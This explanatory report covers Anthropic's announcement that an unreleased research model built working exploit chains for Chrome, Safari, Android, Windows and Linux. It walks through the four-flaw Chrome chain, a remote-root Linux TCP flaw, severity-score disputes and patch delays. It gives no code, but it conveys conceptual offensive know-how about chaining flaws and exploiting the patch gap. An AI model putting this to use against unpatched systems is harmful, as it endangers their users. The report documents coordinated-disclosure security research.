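# Anthropic's unreleased research model and its working exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux

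## What Anthropic announced, and the terms needed to follow it

On 27 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its models had found security flaws in very widely used browsers (Chrome and Safari) and operating systems (Android, Windows and Linux), and had built working attacks that exploit them. The announcement, *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), came from the company's Frontier Red Team. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the group stress-tests AI systems to learn the full extent of what they can do, and prototypes defences against the risks it finds.

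The model has no public name. Anthropic describes it only as an "unreleased, internal research model" and says its staff used it to look for critical flaws in the few months before the post. The post's title places it in the Claude family, the line of models the company sells.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists very different effects on the five platforms. In Chrome, one visit to a web page was enough to run a program on the visitor's computer, outside the browser. In Safari, a malicious site could read data from other sites where the visitor had signed in, such as an email or bank account. On Android, a thief holding a locked phone could copy photos and other data off it through the USB port. On Windows, an attacker could crash a server over the network and keep it down by repeating the attack. On Linux, an attacker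 could run commands on a server with full control of the machine, without a login or any action by a user. Both server attacks work only against machines running a particular network feature.

Anthropic's researchers prompted the research model and tested the results in a lab, and neither they nor The Hacker News reported any use of the exploits in a real attack. Anthropic told the software makers about every flaw before publishing anything, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The makers have since released fixes, the earliest in April 2026 and the latest on 20 October. Anthropic says Google has fixed the Android flaw, but The Hacker News could find no public record of the fix.

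Outsiders can check some of the account. The patches for the other four platforms are public, and Apple and Google both credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes. Anthropic is the only source for the larger claim, that a single model found separate flaws and joined them into working exploits, and for how the work was divided between the model and the people who ran it. Only people with access to the model can repeat the tests, and Krčmář points out in *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, a report for the Czech site Root.cz, that there is no evidence of anyone doing so independently.

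### Vulnerability, exploit, exploit chain

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An *exploit* is a program or an input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the software should prevent. An *exploit chain* uses several vulnerabilities in turn, each to get past a different defence.

Suppose a print shop lets customers upload photos to its website. A small viewer program opens each photo and turns it into a printable page. A second program sends the page to the printer and also has access to customers' accounts. The viewer mishandles certain damaged files. This mistake is a vulnerability, and it may stay in the software for ten years, causing only an occasional crash that nobody investigates. If someone then creates a photo that makes the viewer carry out hidden instructions, that photo is an exploit.

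Taking over the viewer may still gain the attacker very little, because it holds nothing to steal. The shop's programmers expected trouble from strangers' files, so they made sure the viewer could only read the photo and produce a page. To reach the accounts, the attacker needs a second mistake, this time in how the printing program checks the pages it receives. He must then make the viewer send a page that takes advantage of that mistake. The takeover of the viewer and this second step together form an exploit chain.

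Fixing either mistake stops this particular attack, but an attacker can still pair the other mistake with something new. The security firm XBOW did this in a real case in August 2026, when it built its own Chrome chain with the help of AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Google turned out to know about one of the flaws already. XBOW had built the exploit from interchangeable parts and had spares ready, so it replaced that part and the chain still worked.

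Anthropic calls all five of its results "attack chains". The term fits the Chrome result exactly but the Windows result only loosely, since The Hacker News describes a single flaw there.

### Why one flaw is rarely enough

The viewer in the print shop runs in what programmers call a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine. Browsers depend heavily on sandboxes because they routinely download and run code from strangers.

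Chrome has two sandboxes, one inside the other. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), XBOW's account of its exploit chain, describes both. The inner one belongs to V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. It keeps the objects that a page creates inside a reserved area of memory, so that an attacker who corrupts them still cannot run his own code on the processor. The operating system enforces the outer sandbox, which surrounds the whole process that draws the page and still confines an attacker who has completely broken V8. Anthropic's *exploit evals*, which describes a test in which models write exploits for V8, compares full control of the V8 process to control of one browser tab. An attacker with that control can seriously compromise whatever is open in the tab but cannot reach the files on the computer.

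Claude's earlier exploits for Firefox, written before the research model, show how much the outer layer matters. Anthropic called them crude because they worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had deliberately removed the sandbox and some other protections. In the version of Firefox that people use, the remaining defences would have contained the damage. The Chrome exploit of October 2026 ran against an ordinary copy of the browser with its defences in place.

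Most Linux flaws are of little use alone, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. The article is about Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's team counted nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws into one working exploit. Better defences have also made it increasingly hard to achieve much with a single flaw on phones, SecurityWeek reported in its coverage of an exploit buyer that had raised its prices.

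Layers are part of the reason an exploit takes more work than finding a flaw. The other reason is that controlling a program is harder than crashing it. A flaw often first appears as a crash, which a testing tool can detect automatically by feeding the program millions of malformed inputs and recording which ones bring it down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* notes that such tools have existed for decades. But turning a bug into a working exploit has always slowed attackers down. Someone has to understand the program well enough to replace the crash with a chosen effect, make that effect happen reliably, and leave things in a state from which the next step of the chain can begin.

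In 2020, the security company Mandiant looked at 25 *N-days*, vulnerabilities for which the software's maker has already issued a fix. These are easier for an attacker to exploit because he can compare the software before and after the fix to find the flaw. Even so, 16 of the 25 took a month or more to exploit, which gives a rough idea of how long the work takes. Anthropic cites this figure in a study of how far AI models speed up exploit development. The study identifies exploit development as the step most held back by a shortage of people skilled in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its makers' help. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which a lab demonstration includes.

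### Terms for flaws, effects and records

Most of the flaws in the Chrome case belong to a large class called *memory corruption*, in which a program can be made to read or overwrite memory it should not touch. These flaws are dangerous because memory holds both the program's data and the values that determine which instruction it runs next. An attacker who can change those values can take over the program.

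A *use-after-free* is a common form of memory corruption. Programs constantly reserve pieces of memory and later release them. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using a piece after releasing it, even though that piece may now hold other data. According to a SecurityWeek report on an earlier Chrome flaw, an attacker with good timing can fill the released memory with their own content, which the program then treats as its own.

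A *race condition* is a flaw that appears only when two operations happen in an unexpected order. For example, two clerks can follow the rules and still sell the same seat if both check the seating plan before either records the sale. Such flaws are easy to miss in ordinary testing because the problem rarely arises.

Browser security teams routinely fix memory errors. Chrome 156, which completed Google's repairs of the flaws Anthropic found, fixed 353 flaws in all. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) reports that these included 163 memory corruption bugs and 125 use-after-free bugs. The headline is correct only if the two counts do not overlap, in which case they make up about four fifths of the total.

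Other terms describe what an attack achieves. *Remote code execution* means running the attacker's program on someone else's machine over a network. It is usually the most valuable result, because the program can do whatever the software it took over had permission to do. On Linux, the account with full control is called *root*, so remote code execution as root gives the attacker full control of the machine. *Denial of service* means making a system unavailable without taking data from it. It is the mildest result Anthropic reported, though it may still do serious harm to a hospital or a payment company.

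Anthropic also sorts some of its exploits by what the victim has to do. In a "one-click" attack, the victim only has to open a page, typically by following a link. A "zero-click" attack, such as the Linux exploit, requires no action from the victim.

A *CVE* is the public identifier given to a known vulnerability. It consists of those three letters, a year and a serial number, and it lets the software's maker, its customers and the press be sure they mean the same flaw. A *CVSS score* rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether he needs a login or the victim's help, and how much harm he can do. A score of 7 or more counts as high, and 9 or more as critical. Neither record captures chains well. The score usually applies to one flaw at a time, so a flaw with a middling score may make a very serious attack possible when combined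 with others. Some flaws also have no CVE that outsiders can find. The Hacker News could match only two of the three flaws in XBOW's chain to public identifiers.

### Who built such chains before, and at what price

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic says that until now only a few specialist teams have combined several flaws into a working exploit. Those teams worked in security firms, state agencies, and groups that enter hacking contests for prize money.

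The best available figure for the labour comes from Dolan-Gavitt, who built XBOW's chain. He writes that before large language models, a full Chrome chain (one that leads from a web page to the computer itself) would take a team of four around six to nine months, or two to three years of expert work for one person. This is one practitioner's estimate, and XBOW, which builds exploits with AI agents, has an interest in showing that the work was slow without them. But it agrees reasonably well with Mandiant's finding that a single flaw, already public, often took more than a month to exploit.

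The price of an exploit depends on what the buyer plans to do with it. Google buys exploits to fix the flaws they use. In 2012 it held a contest that offered $60,000 for a "Full Chrome exploit" that used only bugs in Chrome itself (Chromium Blog, 2012). Its top reward for a full chain is now $250,000, which it paid to XBOW. Spread over 24 to 36 months of work, that is about $7,000 to $10,000 a month for each person, and the team may have to redo part of the work if Google already knows about one of the flaws. For most people able to do this work, that was not clearly good pay.

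Brokers offer more. They buy exploits for *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and resell them, mostly to government agencies and their contractors. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised up to $3 million for Chrome exploits and up to $3.5 million for Safari exploits, 9to5Mac reported. Its competitor Zerodium had earlier offered $500,000 for exploits of the mobile versions of the same browsers, according to SecurityWeek. The seller had to deliver the whole chain for that money: remote code execution, an escape from the sandbox, and *privilege escalation*, which means gaining more rights on the device than the captured program had. Much of the difference between Google's price and a broker's pays for secrecy, since the broker's customer can use the exploit only until someone repairs the flaws.

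These are advertised maximums, and nobody outside the trade knows what buyers actually pay. According to SecurityWeek, the head of a third broker, Operation Zero, argued that his competitors had not updated their published prices and were probably paying more.

Chains are hard to build, but they can spread once they exist. In September, Arghire (2026) reported in *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days* that several espionage groups had adopted the same ready-made kit, which joins flaws in Chrome to flaws in Windows, and were hurrying to deploy it. A group with such a kit does not need four experts and most of a year to build its own chain. The scarcity of builders therefore limited the number of chains much more than the number of people who could use each one.

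### Sixty-two flaws reported, four in the exploit

Anthropic reported 62 flaws in Chrome that received CVEs and that Google had fixed by the time of Chrome 156. All 62 were rated high or critical, and 13 of them were ways out of a sandbox, according to The Hacker News. The research model had to combine four flaws in its Chrome exploit to get from a web page to the computer. Reports of the announcement tend to give the two figures close together, which makes them easy to confuse. The larger figure counts the flaws found, not the steps in one attack or the number of separate exploits.

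The figure of 62 covers everything fixed as of Chrome 156, which can include fixes Google had already shipped in earlier versions. It is therefore not a share of the 353 fixes in Chrome 156 itself.

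## Chrome: four flaws combined to run a program outside the browser

The research model had to defeat several of Chrome's defences in turn before its exploit could start a program on the visitor's Mac.

### How Chrome contains a malicious page

V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, turns the scripts in a web page into instructions for the processor. To make scripts run fast, V8 makes assumptions about the data they will handle and produces instructions that are correct only while those assumptions hold. If an assumption fails and V8 does not detect it, the instructions can corrupt memory. Google often has to fix such mistakes, and it fixed at least one V8 flaw in each of four Chrome releases between 6 October and 3 November 2026.

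The V8 sandbox limits the damage from such mistakes partly through the way V8 records addresses. Dolan-Gavitt explains that most of a page's objects are in a reserved 4 GiB region, and that V8 records the positions of many of them as distances from the start of the region instead of full memory addresses. An attacker who corrupts one of these records can point it elsewhere in the region but not outside it, because the record is too short to hold an outside address.

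Chrome runs as several processes, each with its own memory. The outer sandbox confines the *renderer process*, which runs V8 and draws the page. When a page needs something the sandbox forbids, such as saving a download, the renderer has to send a request to the *browser process*, which has the user's ordinary rights and checks the request before carrying it out.

An attacker who controls a renderer can try to make the browser process do something it should block, or try to take over the browser process itself. *Stronger with every update* (2026), a post by Google's Chrome security team, gives an example of the first approach. Early in 2026, the team used an AI tool built on Google's Gemini model to search Chrome's code and found a flaw, present for more than 13 years, that let a compromised renderer make the browser process read local files for it. The research model's exploit instead took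 over the browser process.

Taking over the browser process is hard even for someone who has found a flaw in it. In *chrome exploit mitigations*, Esage (2026) describes the protections she met during several weeks of attacking Chrome as an independent researcher. One of these, *address randomisation* (ASLR), places a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can redirect the program does not know where to send it. Another, MiraclePtr, is specific to Chrome and makes many use-after-free flaws much harder to exploit.

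### The four flaws in their order of use

The Hacker News describes the exploit as four flaws used in turn, starting from a malicious page.

The first flaw was a memory corruption bug in V8. JavaScript normally lets a script access only its own objects, and this flaw removed that limit. The attacker could now corrupt memory inside the reserved region, but the V8 sandbox still kept them from running their own instructions on the processor.

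The second flaw let the attacker escape the V8 sandbox and take control of the renderer process. The attacker could then run any instructions in that process and read whatever the page had loaded, but the outer sandbox still prevented them from opening the user's files or starting a program.

The third flaw was a race condition in CacheStorage, a feature that lets websites keep copies of their files on the visitor's device. It let the captured renderer read memory it should not reach and learn how the browser process had arranged its own memory, which defeated address randomisation. This gave the attacker information but did not change how the browser process ran.

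The fourth flaw was a use-after-free in FedCM, the feature that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. Together with the layout learned in the previous step, this flaw let the exploit run code outside the sandbox. MiraclePtr is meant to stop use-after-free flaws, so the research model must have found either a flaw that MiraclePtr does not cover or a way around the protection.

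The third and fourth flaws depend on each other more closely than the rest. An attacker using the FedCM flaw needs the memory layout to know where to send the browser process. Without it, he would have to guess, and a wrong guess would most likely crash the whole browser. The layout would be no use to him if he didn't have the FedCM flaw.

The number of flaws in a chain is a fairly poor guide to how hard it was to build. XBOW's chain needed only one flaw to cross the outer boundary, because it went through Chrome's crash handler, which runs without a sandbox. Anthropic had also reported a browser exploit that Mythos Preview built from four flaws. Reliability is the harder requirement. If each of four steps worked nine times in ten, the whole exploit would work only about two times in three. The Hacker News gives no success rate for the research model's exploit.

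### Why the exploit opened Calculator

In the demonstration, an ordinary copy of Chrome on a Mac loaded the malicious page, and the Calculator app opened within seconds. The user did nothing after the page loaded, which makes this a "one-click" attack in Anthropic's terms.

Researchers have long used Calculator for this purpose. It comes with the operating system and does no harm. Most importantly, a web page should not be able to start it, so when it opens unasked, anyone watching can see that the page has run something outside the browser. besthub.dev's *How Anthropic’s Opus Model Generates Real‑World Chrome Exploits*, an article about an earlier exploit written with Claude, calls an opened calculator a "classic indicator" that an attacker controls the target. XBOW also ended its demonstration by opening Calculator.

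A criminal would replace Calculator with a program that copies documents or steals saved passwords. The same four flaws would let that program run, so opening Calculator is good evidence of a harmful capability.

A program started this way has the rights of the person using the browser, so it can reach much of what that person can. Full control of the Mac would normally take at least one more flaw, and The Hacker News does not report one. The demonstration covers only macOS. Chrome for Windows and Linux shares most of its code with the Mac version, so some or all of the flaws may have existed there too, but an attacker would have had to adapt the exploit because each operating system arranges memory and enforces the outer sandbox differently.

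### The wider search, and who gets the credit

The four flaws came from a much larger search. Of the 62 Chrome flaws in Anthropic's total, the 13 sandbox escapes are probably the most valuable, because V8 flaws are fairly common and an attacker who has one still has to escape the sandbox. An attacker with several escapes could replace the FedCM flaw if Google fixed it, much as XBOW replaced part of its own chain. However, some of the 13 may escape only V8's sandbox, because The Hacker News does not distinguish those from escapes to the computer itself.

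Google publishes a list of security fixes with every Chrome release. Google's list for Chrome 156, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), is dated 20 October and contains 353 fixes. Lists for other releases have the same title, so only the dates distinguish them. A typical line gives the severity, the CVE, the kind of flaw, the affected part of Chrome, who reported it and when, and any reward. Google may withhold the technical details until most users have the fix.

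Chrome 156 fixed six critical flaws. Google credits four of them to Xinyang Ge, a researcher at Anthropic, one to its own staff, and one to "OpenAI Codex Security" (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent). Only one of Ge's four credits reads "Xinyang Ge (Anthropic), assisted by Claude".

A week later, on the day Anthropic published its results, Google released an update to Chrome 156 with 52 more fixes. All four critical fixes are credited to Ge, and two of those entries mention Claude. Ge is credited with at least 15 of the 52 fixes, Google with at least 16 and OpenAI Codex Security with at least four. Anthropic and the security firm Ada Logics are jointly credited with two more.

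One of the Ada Logics entries reads "Reported by Please attribute Anthropic and Ada Logics." Google evidently printed the reporter's request verbatim, which suggests that the credits repeat what the reporter supplied. An entry that names only Ge may therefore describe a flaw that Claude found, or one that Ge found without it. The notes confirm that Anthropic reported many serious flaws and that Claude had some part in a good number of them, but they are weak evidence of how much a person contributed.

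The entries credited to Google are just as hard to interpret. Its security team uses AI models, including some from other developers, to search Chrome for flaws on a large scale, but its entries name only "Google". The credits therefore don't show what share of these flaws AI systems found.

Outsiders also can't easily identify the four flaws in the exploit. The Hacker News links the chain to Chrome 156 as a whole and gives no CVE for any of the flaws. That release fixes a memory corruption flaw in CacheStorage that could be the third one in the chain. Google credits that flaw to Salvatore Gulizia, who reported it on 19 August and received $2,000, so it may well be a different flaw in the same feature.

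### How long the repairs took

The dates in the notes show how long users waited between a report and a release containing the repair. CVE-2026-113271, for example, is a critical use-after-free in Chrome's accessibility code. Ge reported it with Claude's help on 8 October, and Google shipped the repair on 20 October, 12 days later.

The table gives the same calculation for a selection of critical flaws from four lists: the two for Chrome 156, Google's notes of 6 October for Chrome 155 (247 fixes), and its notes of 3 November for Chrome 157 (213 fixes). It includes every critical flaw in those lists whose credit mentions Claude.

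| CVE | Part of Chrome | Credited to | Reported | Released | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-113303 | WebRTC | OpenAI Codex Security | 15 October | 20 October | 5 |
| CVE-2026-106347 | Track | Ge, with Claude | 30 September | 6 October | 6 |
| CVE-2026-106358 | Navigation | Ge, with Claude | 28 September | 6 October | 8 |
| CVE-2026-113271 | Accessibility | Ge, with Claude | 8 October | 20 October | 12 |
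| CVE-2026-118331 | FileAPI | Ge, with Claude | 11 October | 27 October | 16 |
| CVE-2026-113341 | Skia | Google | 3 October | 20 October | 17 |
| CVE-2026-118306 | FileSystem | Ge, with Claude | 7 October | 27 October | 20 |
| CVE-2026-121035 | Prerender | Ge, with Claude | 28 September | 3 November | 36 |
| CVE-2026-121246 | WebGL | Google | 8 September | 3 November | 56 |
| CVE-2026-106382 | Chromecast | Google | 15 July | 6 October | 83 |

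The six critical flaws credited to Ge and Claude took between 6 and 36 days to fix, with a median of 14. Google's own reports appear to have waited longer, but the comparison is unfair because the lists contain only finished repairs, which makes recent reports look quick. The earliest of the six reports dates from 28 September, so any flaw reported since then that needed 80 days to fix could not be listed yet.

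Severity explains only part of the variation in repair times. On 30 September Ge filed at least four reports in quick succession, judging by their almost consecutive numbers. Google rated one of them critical and shipped the repair in 6 days. The other three, rated high, took 34 days. But the Navigation and Prerender flaws in the table were both critical use-after-frees that Ge reported on the same day, and one repair reached users four weeks after the other. Some repairs are harder to write, or to test without breaking something else.

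The release schedule adds to the wait, because Chrome 155, 156 and 157 came out two weeks apart and a fix that misses one version may have to wait for the next. Google shortens the wait for some flaws by releasing smaller updates in between, including one on 27 October. *Google rolls out new Chrome 155 update with 37 security fixes* (Cubbins, 2026) describes another from mid-October, in which seven of the 37 fixes were critical. The three versions and two smaller updates contained 902 security fixes in four weeks.

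Google has sometimes taken much longer to fix critical flaws. Its notes of 25 August for Chrome 152 list one that an outside researcher had reported on 27 March, 151 days earlier, and several that Google's own staff had reported in late May. These are among the oldest reports in that release, so they do not represent its typical repair time, but they show that a critical rating does not guarantee a repair within weeks. Chrome 157 fixed a high-severity flaw that two researchers had reported much earlier, in March 2023.

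On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the current version of Chrome still contained some of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to Google. Chrome 157, which reached users a week later, on 3 November, fixed at least eight flaws that Ge and Claude had reported in September, including the critical one in Prerender. The Hacker News's statement that Google had patched the flaws before Anthropic published covers only those Anthropic described. Anthropic's total of 62 counts only flaws that Google had fixed by Chrome 156, so its researchers had found more than 62 serious flaws in Chrome. The risk to users was probably small, since nobody had published the details of the unpatched flaws.

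A new release protects users only once it is running on their computers. Google's security team describes five steps in the life of a flaw: someone finds it, Google assesses it, Google fixes it, a new version goes out, and the user restarts Chrome. The figures in the table end at the fourth step, the release. Google distributes each version over "days/weeks", and many people leave their browser open for long periods. A copy of Chrome that had not restarted since before 20 October could still have been vulnerable to the whole four-flaw exploit when Anthropic described it on 27 October.

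## Linux: full control of a server, and the wait for patches

The research model's Linux exploit lets a remote attacker run commands as root on a server without logging in or relying on a user to do anything. Linux developers had already fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-98432, when Anthropic described the exploit on 27 October. But most servers get Linux from a company or project that packages it, and two of the biggest of these distributors had not yet released the fix.

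### A flaw in the core of the system

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system. It divides the processor and memory among programs, operates the disks and network hardware, and enforces the limits on what each program may do. Chrome's outer sandbox, for example, depends on the kernel to refuse forbidden requests. An attacker who controls the kernel can remove these limits, read every file and alter any program, and on an ordinary server no other software can stop them.

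The Chrome exploit needed four flaws, but published accounts of the Linux exploit name only one. One can be enough here because the faulty code is part of the kernel, which already runs with full rights.

The kernel also handles network traffic before any other program sees it. A password does not stop the attack, because the program that would ask for one has not yet received the connection. The flaw is therefore present on web servers, databases and remote-login services (Heaton, 2026, *Linux fixed this server flaw on 11 October. Check your distribution has*).

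The faulty code handles TCP, the rules two computers follow to open a connection and make sure that data arrives complete and in order. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) describes the flaw as a race condition in setting up new connections that leads to a use-after-free. It affects connections over IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, and nearly every server still accepts them. The flaw has been in Linux since version 4.4, released in 2016.

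An attack that uses a race condition depends partly on luck, since most attempts presumably miss the brief moment when the two operations overlap. According to Heaton, a failed attempt with Anthropic's exploit does not crash the server, so the attacker can keep trying. He reports that the exploit took 53 minutes in Anthropic's test. The Chrome demonstration took seconds, but speed matters less on a server, which usually runs day and night with nobody watching it, than on a web page that a visitor may close at any moment.

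Heaton writes that less careful use of the flaw usually causes a crash, so an attacker without an exploit as good as Anthropic's would probably find denial of service easier than taking control.

The kernel fix lists Xinyang Ge, the Anthropic researcher who reported many of the Chrome flaws, as the reporter of this one. Anthropic had achieved a similar result earlier, when Mythos Preview built a remote root exploit for FreeBSD, a different operating system.

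### Which servers the exploit works on

Anthropic's exploit works only against a server with a multipath TCP listener. A *listener* is a program that waits for other computers to connect to it, as a web server does. *Multipath TCP* (MPTCP) is an extension of TCP that lets one connection use several network routes at once. An ordinary TCP connection uses only one route, so it breaks when a phone switches from Wi-Fi to the mobile network. With MPTCP, a download that began over Wi-Fi can continue over the mobile network or use both together.

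A Linux program has to request multipath TCP when it starts listening. Programs written in the Go language have done so by default since Go 1.24, released in February 2025, so an administrator can't safely assume that a server with no need for the feature lacks it. The Hacker News reported that the Go Security Team pointed out this default on 29 October, two days after Anthropic's post.

OpenNET's *Удалённо эксплуатируемая уязвимость в TCP-стеке ядра Linux* (2026), a report from a Russian news site about open-source software, says the exploit can work against any server program written in Go, such as the web server Caddy. Go is a popular language for server software. Docker and Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their services, are both written in it.

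That is a little too broad, because programs built with older versions of Go lack the default. OpenNET notes that the attacker must also be able to send packets directly to the program. Many companies have a separate machine that accepts connections from the internet and forwards the requests over its own connections. An outside attacker can't directly reach a Go program behind such a machine, though someone already inside the company's network may be able to.

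The main Linux kernel has supported multipath TCP only since version 5.6, released in 2020. The standard kernels of Ubuntu 16.04, 18.04 and 20.04 are older, so those systems contain the flaw, but this particular exploit should not work on them.

Nobody has published a count of the servers that meet the condition, but there are probably a great many, because Go enables the feature by default. Many of their owners probably never chose to use it.

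Turning off multipath TCP would stop the only exploit known to give control of a server. Several sources recommended this, but Canonical, the company that makes Ubuntu, argues against relying on it in its 2 November post, *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432*. Canonical says that the flaw lies in ordinary connection handling and that the advice rests entirely on Anthropic's description of its own exploit. Heaton reports that the Go team, Red Hat and AlmaLinux also say servers without multipath TCP need the fix. OpenNET considers an exploit that doesn't use multipath TCP possible but reports that nobody has demonstrated one.

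Canonical is right that another route may exist, but it also called security updates "the only appropriate mitigation" when most Ubuntu users could get the update only as a test version. For an administrator who did not want to install a test kernel on a working server, switching the feature off was much better than waiting unprotected. Switching it off is easy to get wrong, though, and the Go team calls its own setting for this fragile.

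Red Hat offered a different stopgap on 30 October, a firewall rule that blocks the known way to trigger the flaw. According to The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw While Ubuntu Releases Fixes* (2026), Red Hat warned that the rule could not fully prevent an attack and might interfere with some legitimate traffic. An ordinary firewall helps if it admits connections only from trusted networks, but a public web server has to accept connections from untrusted networks too.

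### Why the severity scores ran from 5.9 to 9.8

The kernel's CVE team gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat at first gave it 5.9, which it calls Moderate. On 29 October, The Hacker News found that Red Hat was publishing both 5.9, on its web page about the flaw, and 8.1, or Important, in its data file for security software. Oracle and SUSE, which also make Linux distributions, gave it 8.1.

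The difference comes from judgements about how hard the attack is and how much harm it can do. For a flaw of this kind, CVSS version 3.1 adds a number for ease of attack to a number for harm and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. The table applies that formula to a network attack that needs no login or help from a user.

| Difficulty | What the attacker can do | Ease of attack | Harm | Score |
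|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read data, change it and stop the machine | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| High | Read data, change it and stop the machine | 2.22 | 5.87 | 8.1 |
| High | Only stop the machine | 2.22 | 3.60 | 5.9 |

Changing only the difficulty from low to high lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.1. This fits the report in *Ubuntu users slam Canonical over late Linux TCP bug fix* (Sneddon, 2026) that Oracle and SUSE consider the flaw harder to exploit than the kernel team does. Red Hat's 5.9 matches the last row, which suggests that its staff expected only a crash. Heaton gives only the difficult timing as Red Hat's reason, but timing alone would have produced 8.1.

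Before 27 October, someone who had only the CVE record and the fix could easily have concluded that an attack would rarely succeed and, when it did, would only crash the server. The record describes no way of taking control, and neither document mentions multipath TCP.

Anthropic's exploit showed that an attacker could take full control of a server, so a CVSS score of 5.9 is too low. The choice between 8.1 and 9.8 is less clear. Oracle and SUSE followed the rules in choosing 8.1, because the CVSS standard gives repeated attempts to win a race condition as an example of high difficulty. But in practice that difficulty does little to protect a server from an attacker who has a finished program that can fail harmlessly for an hour until it succeeds.

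Red Hat later raised its score to 9.8. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-016 Use-after-free*, a bulletin first published on 30 October, rates the flaw Critical and says that an attacker without a login could use it to run code remotely.

A CVSS score describes the flaw, not any particular server. BaseFortify's *CVE-2026-98432* (2026), an article by a company that sells vulnerability tracking, makes this point to calm readers who had reacted to the 9.8 score. A database server that accepts connections from only two known machines is much safer than a public web server written in Go, even though both have the same flaw and score.

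### From the kernel's developers to the servers

The Linux kernel's developers publish it as source code, but few organisations run that version directly. Most run a *distribution*, such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), which combines a kernel with the other software a computer needs. A distribution's maker typically picks one version of the kernel and keeps it for years so that its customers' programs keep working.

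An upstream fix, meaning one made in the original project, therefore has to go through several more stages. The kernel's developers first copy it into the older versions they still maintain. Each distribution then adapts the fix to its own kernel and builds, tests and releases a new package. Finally, the administrator has to install the package and restart the server, which keeps running the old kernel until then.

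Accounts differ slightly on when the upstream fix came out. Heaton dates it to between 11 and 18 October, and The Hacker News to 15 October, probably because the developers did not fix every kernel version on the same day. The table counts from 15 October, when Canonical published *CVE-2026-98432*, Ubuntu's public record of the flaw.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 15 October |
|---|---|---|
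| 11 to 18 October | Kernel developers release the upstream fix | |
| 15 October | The flaw's CVE becomes public | 0 |
| 27 October | Anthropic describes its exploit | 12 |
| 29 October | Debian, Oracle, SUSE and Amazon have fixes for at least some of their kernels; Ubuntu and RHEL have none | 14 |
| 30 October | Red Hat publishes its bulletin and the temporary firewall rule | 15 |
| 1 November | Red Hat releases fixed kernels for RHEL 8, 9 and 10 | 17 |
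| 2 November | Canonical announces test versions of the fix for Ubuntu 22.04, 24.04 and 26.04 | 18 |
| 9 November | The fixes for those three Ubuntu releases are still in testing | 25 |

On 29 October, Red Hat had no fixed kernel and its website still showed the score of 5.9. After raising its rating to Critical, it released three fixed kernels on 1 November. The speed suggests that the low score had delayed the fix and that Anthropic's post changed Red Hat's priorities. AlmaLinux, a free rebuild of RHEL, put patched kernels into its own testing channel before Red Hat released its fixes.

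By 29 October, Canonical's record already showed the score of 9.8, and Canonical had given the flaw "High" priority, so a low score can't explain the delay at Ubuntu.

Canonical attributes the wait to testing. It tries out new kernels on more than 2,000 certified servers and devices before releasing them to everyone. This guards against faulty kernels, which can stop a machine from starting. An update that did this to thousands of servers might cause more damage than the attack it was meant to prevent. Administrators willing to take the risk could install the fix from Canonical's opt-in testing channel, *-proposed*.

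Many users found this unconvincing. Sneddon reports that Debian had released the fix weeks earlier, and the repair was reportedly a change of two lines. One developer announced that he was moving all his servers off Ubuntu because he no longer trusted it. Canonical tests the whole kernel package, so the small size of the change is a weaker argument than it looks. The comparison with Red Hat is more damaging because Red Hat also sells support to large companies that cannot tolerate a faulty kernel, yet it delivered the fix within days once it treated the flaw as urgent.

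The delay may have come from a system that Canonical introduced to speed up repairs. Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* describes a move to a two-week cycle for kernel updates, with new ones published every week, in response to the "exponential growth of AI-driven CVEs". Each update goes through a fixed testing period, which Sneddon suspects kept the fix from users. A regular schedule works well for many flaws of similar urgency, but poorly for one that needs to be fixed before the others.

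### Were all the flaws already patched?

On 28 October, The Hacker News wrote that the flaws were all "already patched". A day later it reported that Ubuntu and RHEL had no fixed kernel. The Linux project had patched the flaws, but a large share of Linux users did not yet have the fix.

Anthropic worded its post more carefully, saying that the flaw "was patched upstream and backported to all maintained stable kernel branches". (Backporting a fix means adding it to an older version.) This is accurate, but it covers only the work of the kernel's own developers. A reader who runs an Ubuntu server and doesn't know what "upstream" means could easily take it as reassurance.

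For Chrome, one company writes the fix and delivers it to users, so "patched" has a fairly clear meaning. The Chrome flaws that were still unfixed on the day of the announcement were also not public. The Linux case was more dangerous because anyone could read the fix. The developers publicly explained in detail how the flaw arises, which gives a skilled attacker most of what they need to exploit it. Heaton reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, calls the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the *patch gap*, and warns that AI models are making it far quicker to turn a fix into an attack.

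Attackers could study the fix from mid-October, 12 days before Anthropic wrote about it. Anthropic then disclosed that this flaw, one of a great many that kernel developers repair, could give attackers full control of a server, and that they could use multipath TCP to get it. Defenders learned this at the same time, and the Go team and Red Hat both acted on the post within three days, which makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic published too early.

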